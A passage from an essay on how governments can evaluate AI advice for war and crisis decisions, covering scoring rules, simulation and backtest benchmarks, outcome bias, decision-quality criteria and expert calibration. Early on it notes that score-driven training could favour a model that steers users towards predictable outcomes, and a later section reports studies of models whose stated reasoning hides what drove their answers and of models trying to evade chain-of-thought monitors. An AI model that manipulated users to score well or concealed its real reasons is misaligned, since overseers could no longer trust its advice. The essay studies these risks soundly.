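
Each forecast now counts in full, even if its option is unlikely to be chosen. In the example, honest forecasts have a total expected score of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. The false 5% raises the total to 0.63, a worse score, so the adviser no longer gains by lying.

The lottery means that the decision-maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that the chance of this can be as small as one likes, but that small chances make the rewards vary widely. If the worse option has a 1% chance, its score is multiplied by 100 when the lottery picks it.

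No government is likely to accept such a lottery for serious decisions. With a 5% lottery, it would strike the command posts in one case out of 20 even though it expected the strike to prolong the war. It would then have to tell parliament that people had died to give a forecaster a reason to be honest. It would also learn slowly, because at ten decisions a year the lottery would pick the worse option only about once every two years. A ministry could draw lots between options it considers equally good, such as which of two minor agenda items to raise first, but it needs advice least on those decisions.

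Training a language model to improve its score, or keeping whichever model has the best record, could unintentionally favour a model that steers users towards predictable outcomes. A ministry can avoid this when choosing models by scoring them on questions that its own decisions do not affect, such as events in other countries' wars. This gives it a forecasting record that steering has not distorted, but no evidence about how the options it rejects would have turned out.

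### Worlds that can be run again

In a simulation, an evaluator can see how both options turn out. IARPA built its FOCUS programme on this idea. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* gives an example of a counterfactual forecast, the claim that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions. Organisations base many lessons on such claims but can seldom test them.

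IARPA's FOCUS programme, which was due to begin in July 2018 (Intelligence Community News, *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*), looked for methods that would make counterfactual forecasts more accurate. IARPA evaluated the methods by having hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. It says FOCUS helped analysts work out how history would have differed if someone had acted otherwise on a given date, but its summary gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to say how much the methods helped. A related programme, Ground Truth, also used simulations whose workings the organisers knew. According to *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2023), it tested research teams on explaining events, predicting them and prescribing what to do, the last of which is closest to advice.

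*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the method to AI models using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecast what will happen up to 210 turns later. For causal questions, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the altered game run. In two pilots, they turned one civilisation into a republic or gave it 500 pieces of gold.

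On average, all nine models made forecasts closer to the altered game's outcome when they were told about the change than when they were not, though the forecasts may still have been poor. In a separate trial with Claude Opus 4.5, the average Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 on questions about the new republic, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. With an imaginary change that altered nothing, the score was 0.165, so the hypothetical wording alone did not cause the worse result. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations, too small for firm conclusions.

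In their ordinary forecasts from the same games, the models gave a value that each civilisation's treasury should have had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, the treasury fell below that value about half the time. A model that underestimates the chance of bad outcomes this badly could make a risky campaign look safe.

Freeciv differs greatly from a real war. Its computer opponents follow fixed rules, so a model never has to predict how an enemy will adapt. Still, across 30 models, rankings in the game and on real-world ForecastBench questions were moderately correlated (0.43). Astral Codex Ten suggests that how much worse models do on causal forecasts than on ordinary ones may also be similar in the two settings, which would make the game useful for measuring that gap. This is plausible, but nobody can check it for wars.

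### Testing on the past

Waiting for events takes months or years, so evaluators often use backtests instead, in which the model forecasts past events from the information available at the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, lists a large example called *BTF-3*. It has 1,907 questions about events whose outcomes are already known, which models research in a frozen copy of the internet. Such a snapshot limits what the model reads during the test but doesn't remove what it learned in training, although the Hindustan Times describes using one as wiping a bot's memory.

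A model trained on text from 2026 may have learned how a crisis in 2025 ended, a problem that *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls temporal knowledge leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to ignore everything after a certain date still had an advantage on events from before the end of their training data, even when their written reasoning referred to nothing after that date. An evaluator therefore cannot detect this leakage by reading the reasoning.

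Later knowledge can also leak into a test through the source material or the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search, limited to earlier dates, that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. The article was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, so its appearance in the results hinted at the attack. If an evaluator in 2026 asks whether a war will end before 2040 and can already score the answer, the war must have ended, so the question gives away its answer. The paper recommends using only questions whose answer the evaluator could have confirmed by the time of the test, whichever answer turned out to be true.

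Choosing cases from old news causes a related bias. Newspapers write less about crises that died down, so evaluators will mostly find those that became wars. A model that always expects escalation will do well on such a set. To avoid this, an evaluator could set a selection rule in advance, such as taking every border incident in a given register, including those that led to nothing.

Even a carefully designed test can accidentally give a model information about later events. Li and colleagues gave their models only articles published before each moment in the Iran war. Yet one answer they quote for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader, which their timeline dates to 3 March. The answer may be filed under the wrong date, or a website may have updated an article after publication.

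The safest test of a current model uses events from after its training data ends, but each new model leaves fewer such events to use. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* describes a set of questions from late 2025, about 11% of them on international security and diplomacy. Claude Opus 4.7, trained on data up to January 2026, showed leakage of the outcomes, so the evaluators could not use the set to test it.

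Another remedy is to train a model only on text written before a chosen date. A model trained on nothing later than 1990 could not have learned how the Yugoslav wars ended, so researchers could test it on forecasts that span decades. But each starting date needs its own model, wrongly dated documents can still leak later information, and there is less old text to learn from. A model trained this way may be much weaker than the one a ministry wants to use, so its results would be weak evidence about the ministry's model.

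### A memo on the Iran war

In 2026, after the United States had joined Israel in attacking Iran, Alex de Waal, a researcher on conflict and peacemaking, ran an informal backtest, which he describes in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* He asked Anthropic's model Claude to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president on the possible results of joining an Israeli attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader. He told Claude to use only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier.

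Claude wrote it in about four minutes. It warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear, and it gave probabilities for four scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse in Iran | 10–15% |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate, with hardliners stronger | 35–45% |
| Deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards | near zero |

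The exercise shows that a widely available model can quickly produce a specific, readable warning, including a section on where American and Israeli aims would diverge. A president who read it beforehand would have had a list of risks to raise with his advisers. The exercise is much weaker evidence that Claude would have foreseen the war.

De Waal checked that all the memo's sources dated from 26 February or earlier, but Claude may still have learned of later events in training or seen them in a search. He does not name the model version, so readers cannot compare its training date with the start of the war. He told Claude to use only earlier material, a kind of instruction that *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found ineffective. The request also described an attack that had already happened and asked specifically how Iran would retaliate.

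The memo's four scenarios are hard to score because they overlap and the memo sets no date for judging them. A war that lasted for months, spread across the region and left hardliners stronger would fit two of them. Even if everyone agreed that the second scenario had occurred, that single result would be weak evidence that the memo's forecast was better than a guess. The memo gave that scenario a probability of about 45%, which is 1.8 times the 25% it would get from someone who considered all four equally likely.

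A correct forecast also would not have shown that attacking was the wrong choice. The memo's advice to the president was to weigh alternatives such as sabotage, sanctions and stronger guarantees to Israel, but the published scenarios cover only the attack. Without forecasts for the alternatives, the president could not compare them with an attack on the same terms. Even with those forecasts, the outcomes of the options he rejected would have stayed unknown. Whether the memo's reasoning was sound given what anyone knew in February is a separate question.

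A better version of the exercise would not have taken much more work. De Waal could have used a model whose training ended before the war, turned off its search, and asked for 20 memos instead of one, with events and dates precise enough to score. He could also have requested the same memo about attacks that earlier presidents considered and called off. If Claude predicted a regional war and a closed strait every time, its warning about this attack would mean much less.

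## Can one decision be judged apart from its outcome?

A reviewer can ask whether Claude's memo on Iran was sound given what was known in February 2026, however the war went. This doesn't require knowing what would have happened under a different decision, because the reviewer examines how an adviser reached its recommendation instead of what followed. But reviewers usually know what followed, and knowing it changes how they see the decision.

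### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student rated this decision twice, once when the operation succeeded and once when the man died, with other cases in between. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

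The students had all the information the physician had, so the man's death gave them no evidence about the quality of the decision. Even so, across seven such pairs of cases, they rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well. Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, a much larger sample than the original 20. This time each person saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among the 44 who thought it should not. The replication used a single medical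 case and members of the public, so the effect on professional reviewers of military advice could be smaller.

The bias persists even when people know what the other option would have produced. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chooses a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300, then learns what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

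Another experiment tested how outcomes affect trust in an adviser. Students imagined a classmate betting on their behalf by choosing between an ordinary deck of cards, half red and half black, and one of unknown composition. A red card won $20. In two versions, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and the ordinary deck second. After a win, switching decks was a slight mistake, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has many red cards. After a loss, switching was sensible. But of the 29 students told that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 told that the classmate had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. A ministry that extends an AI system's role after two lucky recommendations would make the same mistake of judging an adviser by outcomes rather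 than by the quality of its choices.

A related error, hindsight bias, distorts people's estimates of the probabilities. Baron and Hershey describe Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, in which people who knew how a situation had ended overestimated the probability that others would have given that ending beforehand. Outcome bias persists even when everyone knows the probabilities, and in a real review the two errors could add up.

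Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about the quality of a decision. If a reviewer doesn't know what a general knew, a defeat is a reason to suspect that the general ignored a warning. A ministry that uses an AI adviser can often remove this uncertainty by keeping the full request, the documents supplied and the answer. The reviewer still won't know what the model learned in training, but will have much less need to guess from the result. Outcomes can also improve estimates for later decisions of the same kind, but this helps little when no similar decision will follow.

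### What a reviewer can grade instead

Decision analysis, a field the engineer Ronald Howard named in the 1960s, treats a decision as a bet, so someone can choose well and still lose. In *Decision Quality* (2016), Spetzler, Winter and Meyer break a good decision into six elements: a suitable framing of the problem, creative alternatives, reliable information, clear values, sound reasoning and commitment to act. They hold that a decision is only as good as its weakest element, so excellent information cannot make up for considering only one option.

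American intelligence agencies have criteria for written analysis, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate facts from assumptions, consider alternatives, argue clearly and explain any change from earlier judgements. They must also express uncertainty in standard terms, such as "likely" or "probably" for a probability of 55% to 80%.

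The two sets of criteria overlap on evidence and reasoning but serve different purposes. ICD 203 applies to analysts who inform policymakers without advocating a policy, so it does not cover how much risk of war a disputed island is worth, a question that is central to decision analysis. "Alternatives" in ICD 203 mainly means other explanations of the evidence or other ways events could develop, while decision analysts use the word for other things the government could do. ICD 203 also has a standard for accuracy, which a reviewer cannot assess until later. An AI adviser that recommends a course of action therefore needs to meet both sets of criteria.

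Here is an invented piece of AI advice to a government that wants a neighbour to withdraw its troops from a disputed island:

"A naval blockade of the neighbour's main port offers the best chance of a withdrawal without open war. The port handles 80% of the country's fuel imports, and similar pressure has worked before. The country's leaders will probably back down within a month. Air strikes would be quicker but riskier. The blockade carries some danger of a clash at sea. The navy should begin as soon as possible."

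The memo reads well, but it does badly on most of the criteria.

| Criterion | What the memo contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Aims stated | Withdrawal without open war; nothing on the cost or on shortages among civilians | Partial |
| Alternatives considered | Air strikes, but not talks, sanctions or waiting | Poor |
| Evidence for and against | One figure without a source; unnamed successes and no failures | Poor |
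| Probabilities given | "Probably" for the blockade; none for air strikes or for doing nothing | Partial |
| Risks of the preferred option | A clash at sea, with no estimate of how likely it is or where it might lead | Partial |
| Plans for failure | None | Poor |

A decision analyst would ask the adviser to put the missing judgements into numbers. Let open war be worth 0 to the government, a peaceful withdrawal 100, and the present situation some value *v* in between. If the blockade has a 55% chance of bringing a withdrawal, a 15% chance of causing a war and a 30% chance of changing nothing, its expected value is

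0.55 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.30 × *v* = 55 + 0.3*v*

If doing nothing would preserve the present situation, the blockade is better only when 55 + 0.3*v* is greater than *v*, so *v* must be below about 79. If the chance of war is 25% and the chance of withdrawal 45%, *v* must be below about 64. A minister who values the present situation at 70 should therefore choose the blockade under the first set of estimates but not under the second. The reviewer can check this before the blockade begins, and can see that the advice depends heavily on an estimate the memo left out.

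### Does a good process bring good results?

The blockade might still succeed, and a carefully argued alternative might fail. A government has reason to care about grades for process only if better processes tend to bring better results, and two studies of past crises suggest that they do.

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises after the Second World War. They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, which Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, list in full:

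- incomplete survey of alternatives
- incomplete survey of objectives
- failure to re-examine the preferred choice
- failure to re-examine rejected alternatives
- poor search for information
- bias in processing the information
- failure to plan for contingencies

The blockade memo has at least four of these symptoms. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected vital American interests and international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

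Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They defined each feature of the process and coded the cases from published case studies, while 21 foreign-policy experts rated the outcomes. In their regressions, group structure and information handling were both significantly related to the outcomes. An earlier study, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), built on the work on the 19 crises and examined the causes of errors in handling information. The conditions it identified include the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and of methodical procedures.

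Both samples are small, with 19 and 31 cases. If each showed a correlation of 0.6 between process and outcome (an assumed figure), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.83 for the smaller sample and from about 0.31 to 0.79 for the larger. Such results would support the claim that process matters but leave the size of its effect very uncertain.

Outcome bias could also have produced part of the relationship. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reports that Herek and colleagues scored process and outcomes independently. This stops a coder's rating of one from directly influencing the rating of the other, but the coder can still know how the decision turned out. Anyone who reads an account of the Bay of Pigs invasion knows that it failed, and so did whoever wrote the account. Failures also attract more scrutiny. Baron and Hershey observe that governments seldom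 set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, so the record of a failed decision may contain more evidence of mistakes.

The replication of the heart case gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. With two groups of equal size, a gap of *d* standard deviations between their average ratings corresponds to a correlation of

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

The physician's decision was identical in both groups, yet *d* was 1.10, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.48 between the outcome and the rated quality of the decision. Trained coders with written definitions are probably less biased than the public, but even a much smaller bias would make process look more important than it is.

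A hard crisis could also cause both a poor decision process and a bad outcome. An enemy attack with two hours' warning, for example, leaves little time to survey alternatives and may end badly whatever the president does. Schafer and Crichlow found that situational factors, such as stress and time constraints, mattered very little, which is evidence against this explanation. It is not conclusive, because a crisis can be hard in other ways, such as when the president faces a stronger enemy or has no good options.

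*Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) argues that new evidence on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, revealed serious problems with the 1987 study, chiefly because its sources were incomplete. It is also unclear where one decision ends and the next begins. Esser describes a reanalysis by McCauley that splits the missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers first agreed quickly that they needed a tough military response, then carefully considered which one and settled on a naval blockade. McCauley classed the first decision as groupthink, in which a group's desire to agree overrides its judgement, and the second as its opposite. Because the crisis had only one outcome, we cannot tell from it which of the two processes deserves the credit.

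Researchers who study the same event can disagree about how the decision was made. According to Esser, Smith found every symptom of groupthink in President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, while Tetlock and colleagues, using a more systematic method, found that the case did not fit the groupthink pattern.

In a fairer test, coders would grade documents written before each outcome, with names removed, from crises too obscure for the coders to recognise. Until someone runs such a test, the crisis studies are a reasonable basis for sending back a memo with no alternatives and no plan for failure, but they are not precise enough to show how much a better memo would improve the chance of success.

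### Do the criteria carry over to AI?

The studies concern groups of people, and the same symptoms may not mean the same thing in an AI system. When a president's advisers list six options and a drawback for each, they have probably spent hours arguing and may have changed some minds. A language model can produce the same list in seconds. If told to follow ICD 203, it could probably rewrite the blockade memo to earn a higher grade on every row of the table and still recommend the blockade for the same unstated reasons. The criteria would still catch careless memos, but a high grade would be weaker evidence of careful thought.

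Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave two early models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

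Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are somewhat better at disclosing what influenced them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and checked whether models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may be out of date. In the backtests described earlier, models similarly used their knowledge of later events even when their reasoning did not mention any.

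More encouragingly, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Scheduling the refuelling of 200 aircraft is probably such a task, but choosing between a blockade and air strikes may not be, because a model can name either option without writing out any steps.

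A reviewer can test the blockade memo for faithfulness by changing the facts it relies on. The memo's main argument is that the port handles 80% of fuel imports, so the reviewer could send the same request 20 times with that figure and 20 times with 8%. If the model recommends a blockade 18 times in each set, the fuel figure had little effect on the recommendation. The reviewer could also add a detail that should not matter, such as that the admiral who asked for the memo favours a blockade. If recommendations for a blockade rise from 10 in 20 to 18 in 20 and no memo mentions the admiral, the memos have left out a cause of the recommendation.

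People also give incomplete reasons for their judgments. Four of Baron and Hershey's students said that the outcome had not affected their ratings, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher. A reviewer can ask a general what influenced a decision, but the answer may be no more reliable than the students' answers were. A reviewer can rerun a model's decision under altered conditions, which nobody can do with a general who remembers the first time.

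How much faithfulness matters depends on how the official uses the memo. If its argument is sound and its facts are correct, the official can rely on it however the adviser arrived at it, just as a proof is valid even if the mathematician guessed the theorem first. But few arguments about war are that complete. An official who accepts "probably within a month" is trusting the adviser's judgement, and needs to know whether it came from the history of blockades or from the admiral's preference. The official also can't tell from an unfaithful memo how the adviser would respond if the facts changed.

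### Learning from one event

After the decision, an organisation can learn more from a single event than whether it ended well. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), March, Sproull and Tamuz describe how it can examine the event in more detail and from several points of view. They also describe how it can consider what nearly happened or could have happened, and treat those possibilities as additional, if less certain, experience.

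For the blockade, the first approach means checking the steps in the adviser's argument as well as the result. If the adviser is right, tankers will turn back, fuel prices will rise and the army will start to ration fuel before the leaders give way. If the troops withdraw after a month but fuel prices have not changed, the blockade probably worked for some other reason, or something else caused the withdrawal. The ministry would learn this from a single blockade.

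The second approach uses near misses. Suppose that ten ships resist boarding during the blockade and nobody opens fire. One officer may conclude that the crews are well trained, and another that the navy came close to war ten times. March and colleagues similarly argue that when pilots narrowly avoid a collision, the event is evidence of both danger and the ability to escape it. By the calculation for clean records, ten such incidents without a shot are compatible with a chance of up to 26% that the next one ends in shooting. Reviewers who looked only at the outcome would count the blockade as a success and might not record the ten incidents.

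Outcomes that could have happened are harder to use as evidence, because investigators have to imagine them and may know what actually happened. They will easily imagine disaster after a narrow escape, but less easily after a quiet month in which an enemy submarine went undetected. The ministry can reduce this problem by deciding before the blockade which incidents to log, such as any exchange of radar locks or any boarding that meets resistance.

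### Sealing the advice

The simplest way to keep the outcome from biasing reviewers is to have them grade the advice before anyone acts on it. If there is no time for that, the ministry can seal a record and have people who don't know the result grade it later. Finding such people is feasible for a secret negotiation, but much harder for a war that has been widely reported.

A useful record of AI advice would contain the request, all the documents the system received, the full answer, and the model's version and settings. It would also include the forecasts for options the government rejected. Nobody will be able to score those forecasts, but sealing them prevents an official from later claiming falsely that the adviser had warned against talks. The record should also state what the decision-maker did with the advice, because if the memo recommended a blockade and the minister chose sanctions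 instead, a later war is not evidence about the blockade.

To show that nobody has altered the record, the ministry can compute a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters derived from the record. Changing even a comma produces a different string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. The ministry can give the hash to an auditor or a parliamentary committee on the day of the decision and keep the record secret. If an inquiry opens the record years later, it can recompute the hash and compare it with the original.

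A hash proves that a file has not changed, but not that it is the only one. If a model recommends a blockade in 15% of its answers, a staff that wants a blockade and asks ten times has an 80% chance of getting at least one memo that recommends it. The staff could then seal that memo and delete the others. The system therefore has to log every request automatically, including abandoned ones. Later reviewers will also need the version of the model that wrote the memo, because they can't repeat the test with the fuel figures on any other version. Developers retire old versions, so a government that rents its model would have to arrange for the developer to keep a copy.

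## How far can expert judges be trusted?

People who unseal a record of AI advice need someone to grade it, and a panel of retired generals, ambassadors and intelligence officers is the obvious choice. These experts can check a memo against process criteria, such as whether it considers alternatives, but so can a careful reviewer from another field. A ministry turns to experts because it hopes they can also judge whether a recommended action, such as a blockade, is a good idea. That hope is justified only if a career in strategic affairs teaches people to recognise good strategy.

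### When experience makes people accurate

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who chose well without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong. When they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, they expected to disagree on many issues but found that they agreed on most. They describe skilled intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory, and argue that people develop it only if their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues to what is going on and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

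Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Infections produce recurring signs, a nurse sees many infants, and a later blood test shows whether a suspicion was right. Skill can develop even when the signs are fallible, as it does in poker, where a good bet often loses.

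Strategic affairs have few regular patterns and offer little prompt feedback. An ambassador might negotiate five ceasefires in a career, each with a different opponent, and wait years to see whether one holds. Kahneman and Klein cite long-term political forecasting as a task that people don't get better at with experience. They argue that Tetlock's experts did poorly because large historical developments are too complex to forecast, not because of failings in the experts themselves. Later tournaments showed that some people forecast well over months, so this conclusion applies best to long-range judgements, such as whether a settlement will outlast the leaders who sign it.

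People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but did not wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. A general who believes that a neighbouring country understands only force could be misled in the same way, if each show of force provokes a hostile reply that seems to confirm the belief.

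Most professionals are expert in some parts of their work and not in others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise." They cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those that performed poorly. But *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) counts intelligence analysis among the fields where important tasks arguably meet the two conditions. Both views could be correct, because analysts do several kinds of work. An analyst may be excellent at recognising a missile launcher in an image but no better than a layperson at explaining why the enemy moved it.

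A ministry cannot identify reliable judgements by asking experts how sure they are. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends more on how well their information fits together than on how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very confident. Language models write fluent, consistent memos whether or not the advice is sound, so these memos may make the judges overconfident in the same way.

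### How well calibrated are national security officials?

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending advanced courses at four military education institutions, including the US National War College. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned current facts, which Friedman could check at once, and some were forecasts. A random subset of officials answered in words instead of percentages.

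| Officials' answer | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Individually, 68% of them scored worse than 0.250. They had some knowledge, since the statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Being less certain in every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A group of 775 people recruited to take one of the same surveys was about as overconfident.

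Officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they read. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110% on average and exceeded 100% on 244. A panel asked "Will this plan succeed?" may therefore rate the plan's chances higher than one asked "Will this plan fail?", so it would be better to ask half the judges each question.

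Officials' scores improved after they read a warning that earlier participants had been overconfident, which took about two minutes. The randomly chosen officials who read it averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. Any panel could read such a warning before it starts, but the officials who read it still did worse on average than a person who always answers 50%.

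The survey answers were quick, and Friedman presents them as a measure of intuition rather than considered analysis. He cites a study in which Mandel and Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. Survey writers may also prefer statements with surprising answers, which would make anyone look overconfident. The survey figures are a good reason to test a panel's calibration, but they do not show how large the errors would be among judges who spend an hour on each memo.

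### Cooke's classical model

Some experts are much better calibrated than others, so an evaluator can test them and give more weight to those who do well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this in the 1980s and calls it the classical model. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the hazards of an erupting volcano on Montserrat.

The analyst first collects questions from the experts' field whose answers the experts don't know and the analyst knows or will soon learn. One might be how many ceasefire violations monitors recorded along a certain border last March. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true number has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

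Suppose two experts each answer ten questions, and the analyst counts where the true values fell.

| Position of the true value | Expected count | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | – | 0.83 | 0.000005 |

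To get the score, the analyst measures how far the observed shares *s*ᵢ are from the expected shares *p*ᵢ over *N* questions:

*R* = 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have an *R* at least as large as the one observed. Statisticians approximate it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. For A, *R* is 0.89 and the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. For B, *R* is 27.3. Eight of the ten true values fell outside the ranges that B was 90% certain would contain them, which would almost never happen to a calibrated expert.

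An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also measures informativeness. If *w*ᵢ is the share of all plausible values that range *i* covers, the score for one question is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *w*ᵢ)

Suppose the plausible number of violations runs from 0 to 200. An expert who gives the values 40, 60 and 90 scores 0.98, while one who gives 10, 70 and 170 scores 0.08. The analyst averages this score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The panel's answer to the question that matters is the weighted average of its members' probability distributions.

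Calibration dominates the product, so even if B were three times as informative as A, A would get more than 50,000 times the weight. Such gaps occur in practice. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than one-third of the experts in those studies were statistically accurate.

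Among reasonably good experts, luck matters more. If the true answer to one of A's questions had been just above A's 95% value instead of just below it, A's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31, and A's weight would have dropped too.

### Does the weighting hold up on new questions?

Experts' weights that fit the questions used to set them might fail on others. To test this, an analyst can set the weights with eight of ten questions, score the weighted panel on the other two, and repeat for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. The analyst then compares the weighted panel with an equally weighted one.

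In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared weighted and unweighted expert panels across 49 studies with 530 experts. The weighted panel had the better combined score in 42 of the studies. If weighting made no difference, a result at least this one-sided would occur by chance less than once in five million tries. They also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If experts differed only by luck, performance should have varied as much in the shuffled panels as in the real ones, but it varied far less.

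The weighted panels' advantage came from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. On the new questions, their calibration scores averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equal panels. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. This is a real but small drawback of weighting for an official whose main worry is overconfidence.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. One by Clemen found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and two by Lin and Cheng disagreed with each other. Those tests removed one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke consider unfair to weighting because an expert who did badly on the removed question gains weight for that question. The criticism is sound, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the two most favourable tests.

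Asking experts for ranges instead of best guesses helps even when their answers are weighted equally. At the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when the analysts combined the full distributions and took the median of the result, they got close to 200.

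None of this shows that the best experts on answerable questions are also the best on strategic ones. Colson and Cooke point out that analysts consult experts because they can seldom observe the quantities in question. The tests therefore show only that experts who do well on some answerable questions do well on others from the same study. A diplomat might know the monitors' statistics thoroughly and still misjudge how an enemy leader would react to losing a port. This is likely because expertise is fractionated, meaning that people can be skilled at some tasks in their field but not at others.

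Friedman's results are slightly more encouraging, because officials were overconfident about both current facts and forecasts, and even more so about forecasts. But these results describe officials as a group, and don't show that the individuals who do best on facts also do best on forecasts. A ministry could reduce this problem by testing its experts on questions close to the decision, such as how many trucks will cross the disputed border next week. An AI adviser can take the same test if the answers were not in its training data. The classical model handles only quantities with a true value, so it can improve the forecasts behind a recommendation but not the judgement of what the disputed territory is worth.

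### Judging the judges without an answer key

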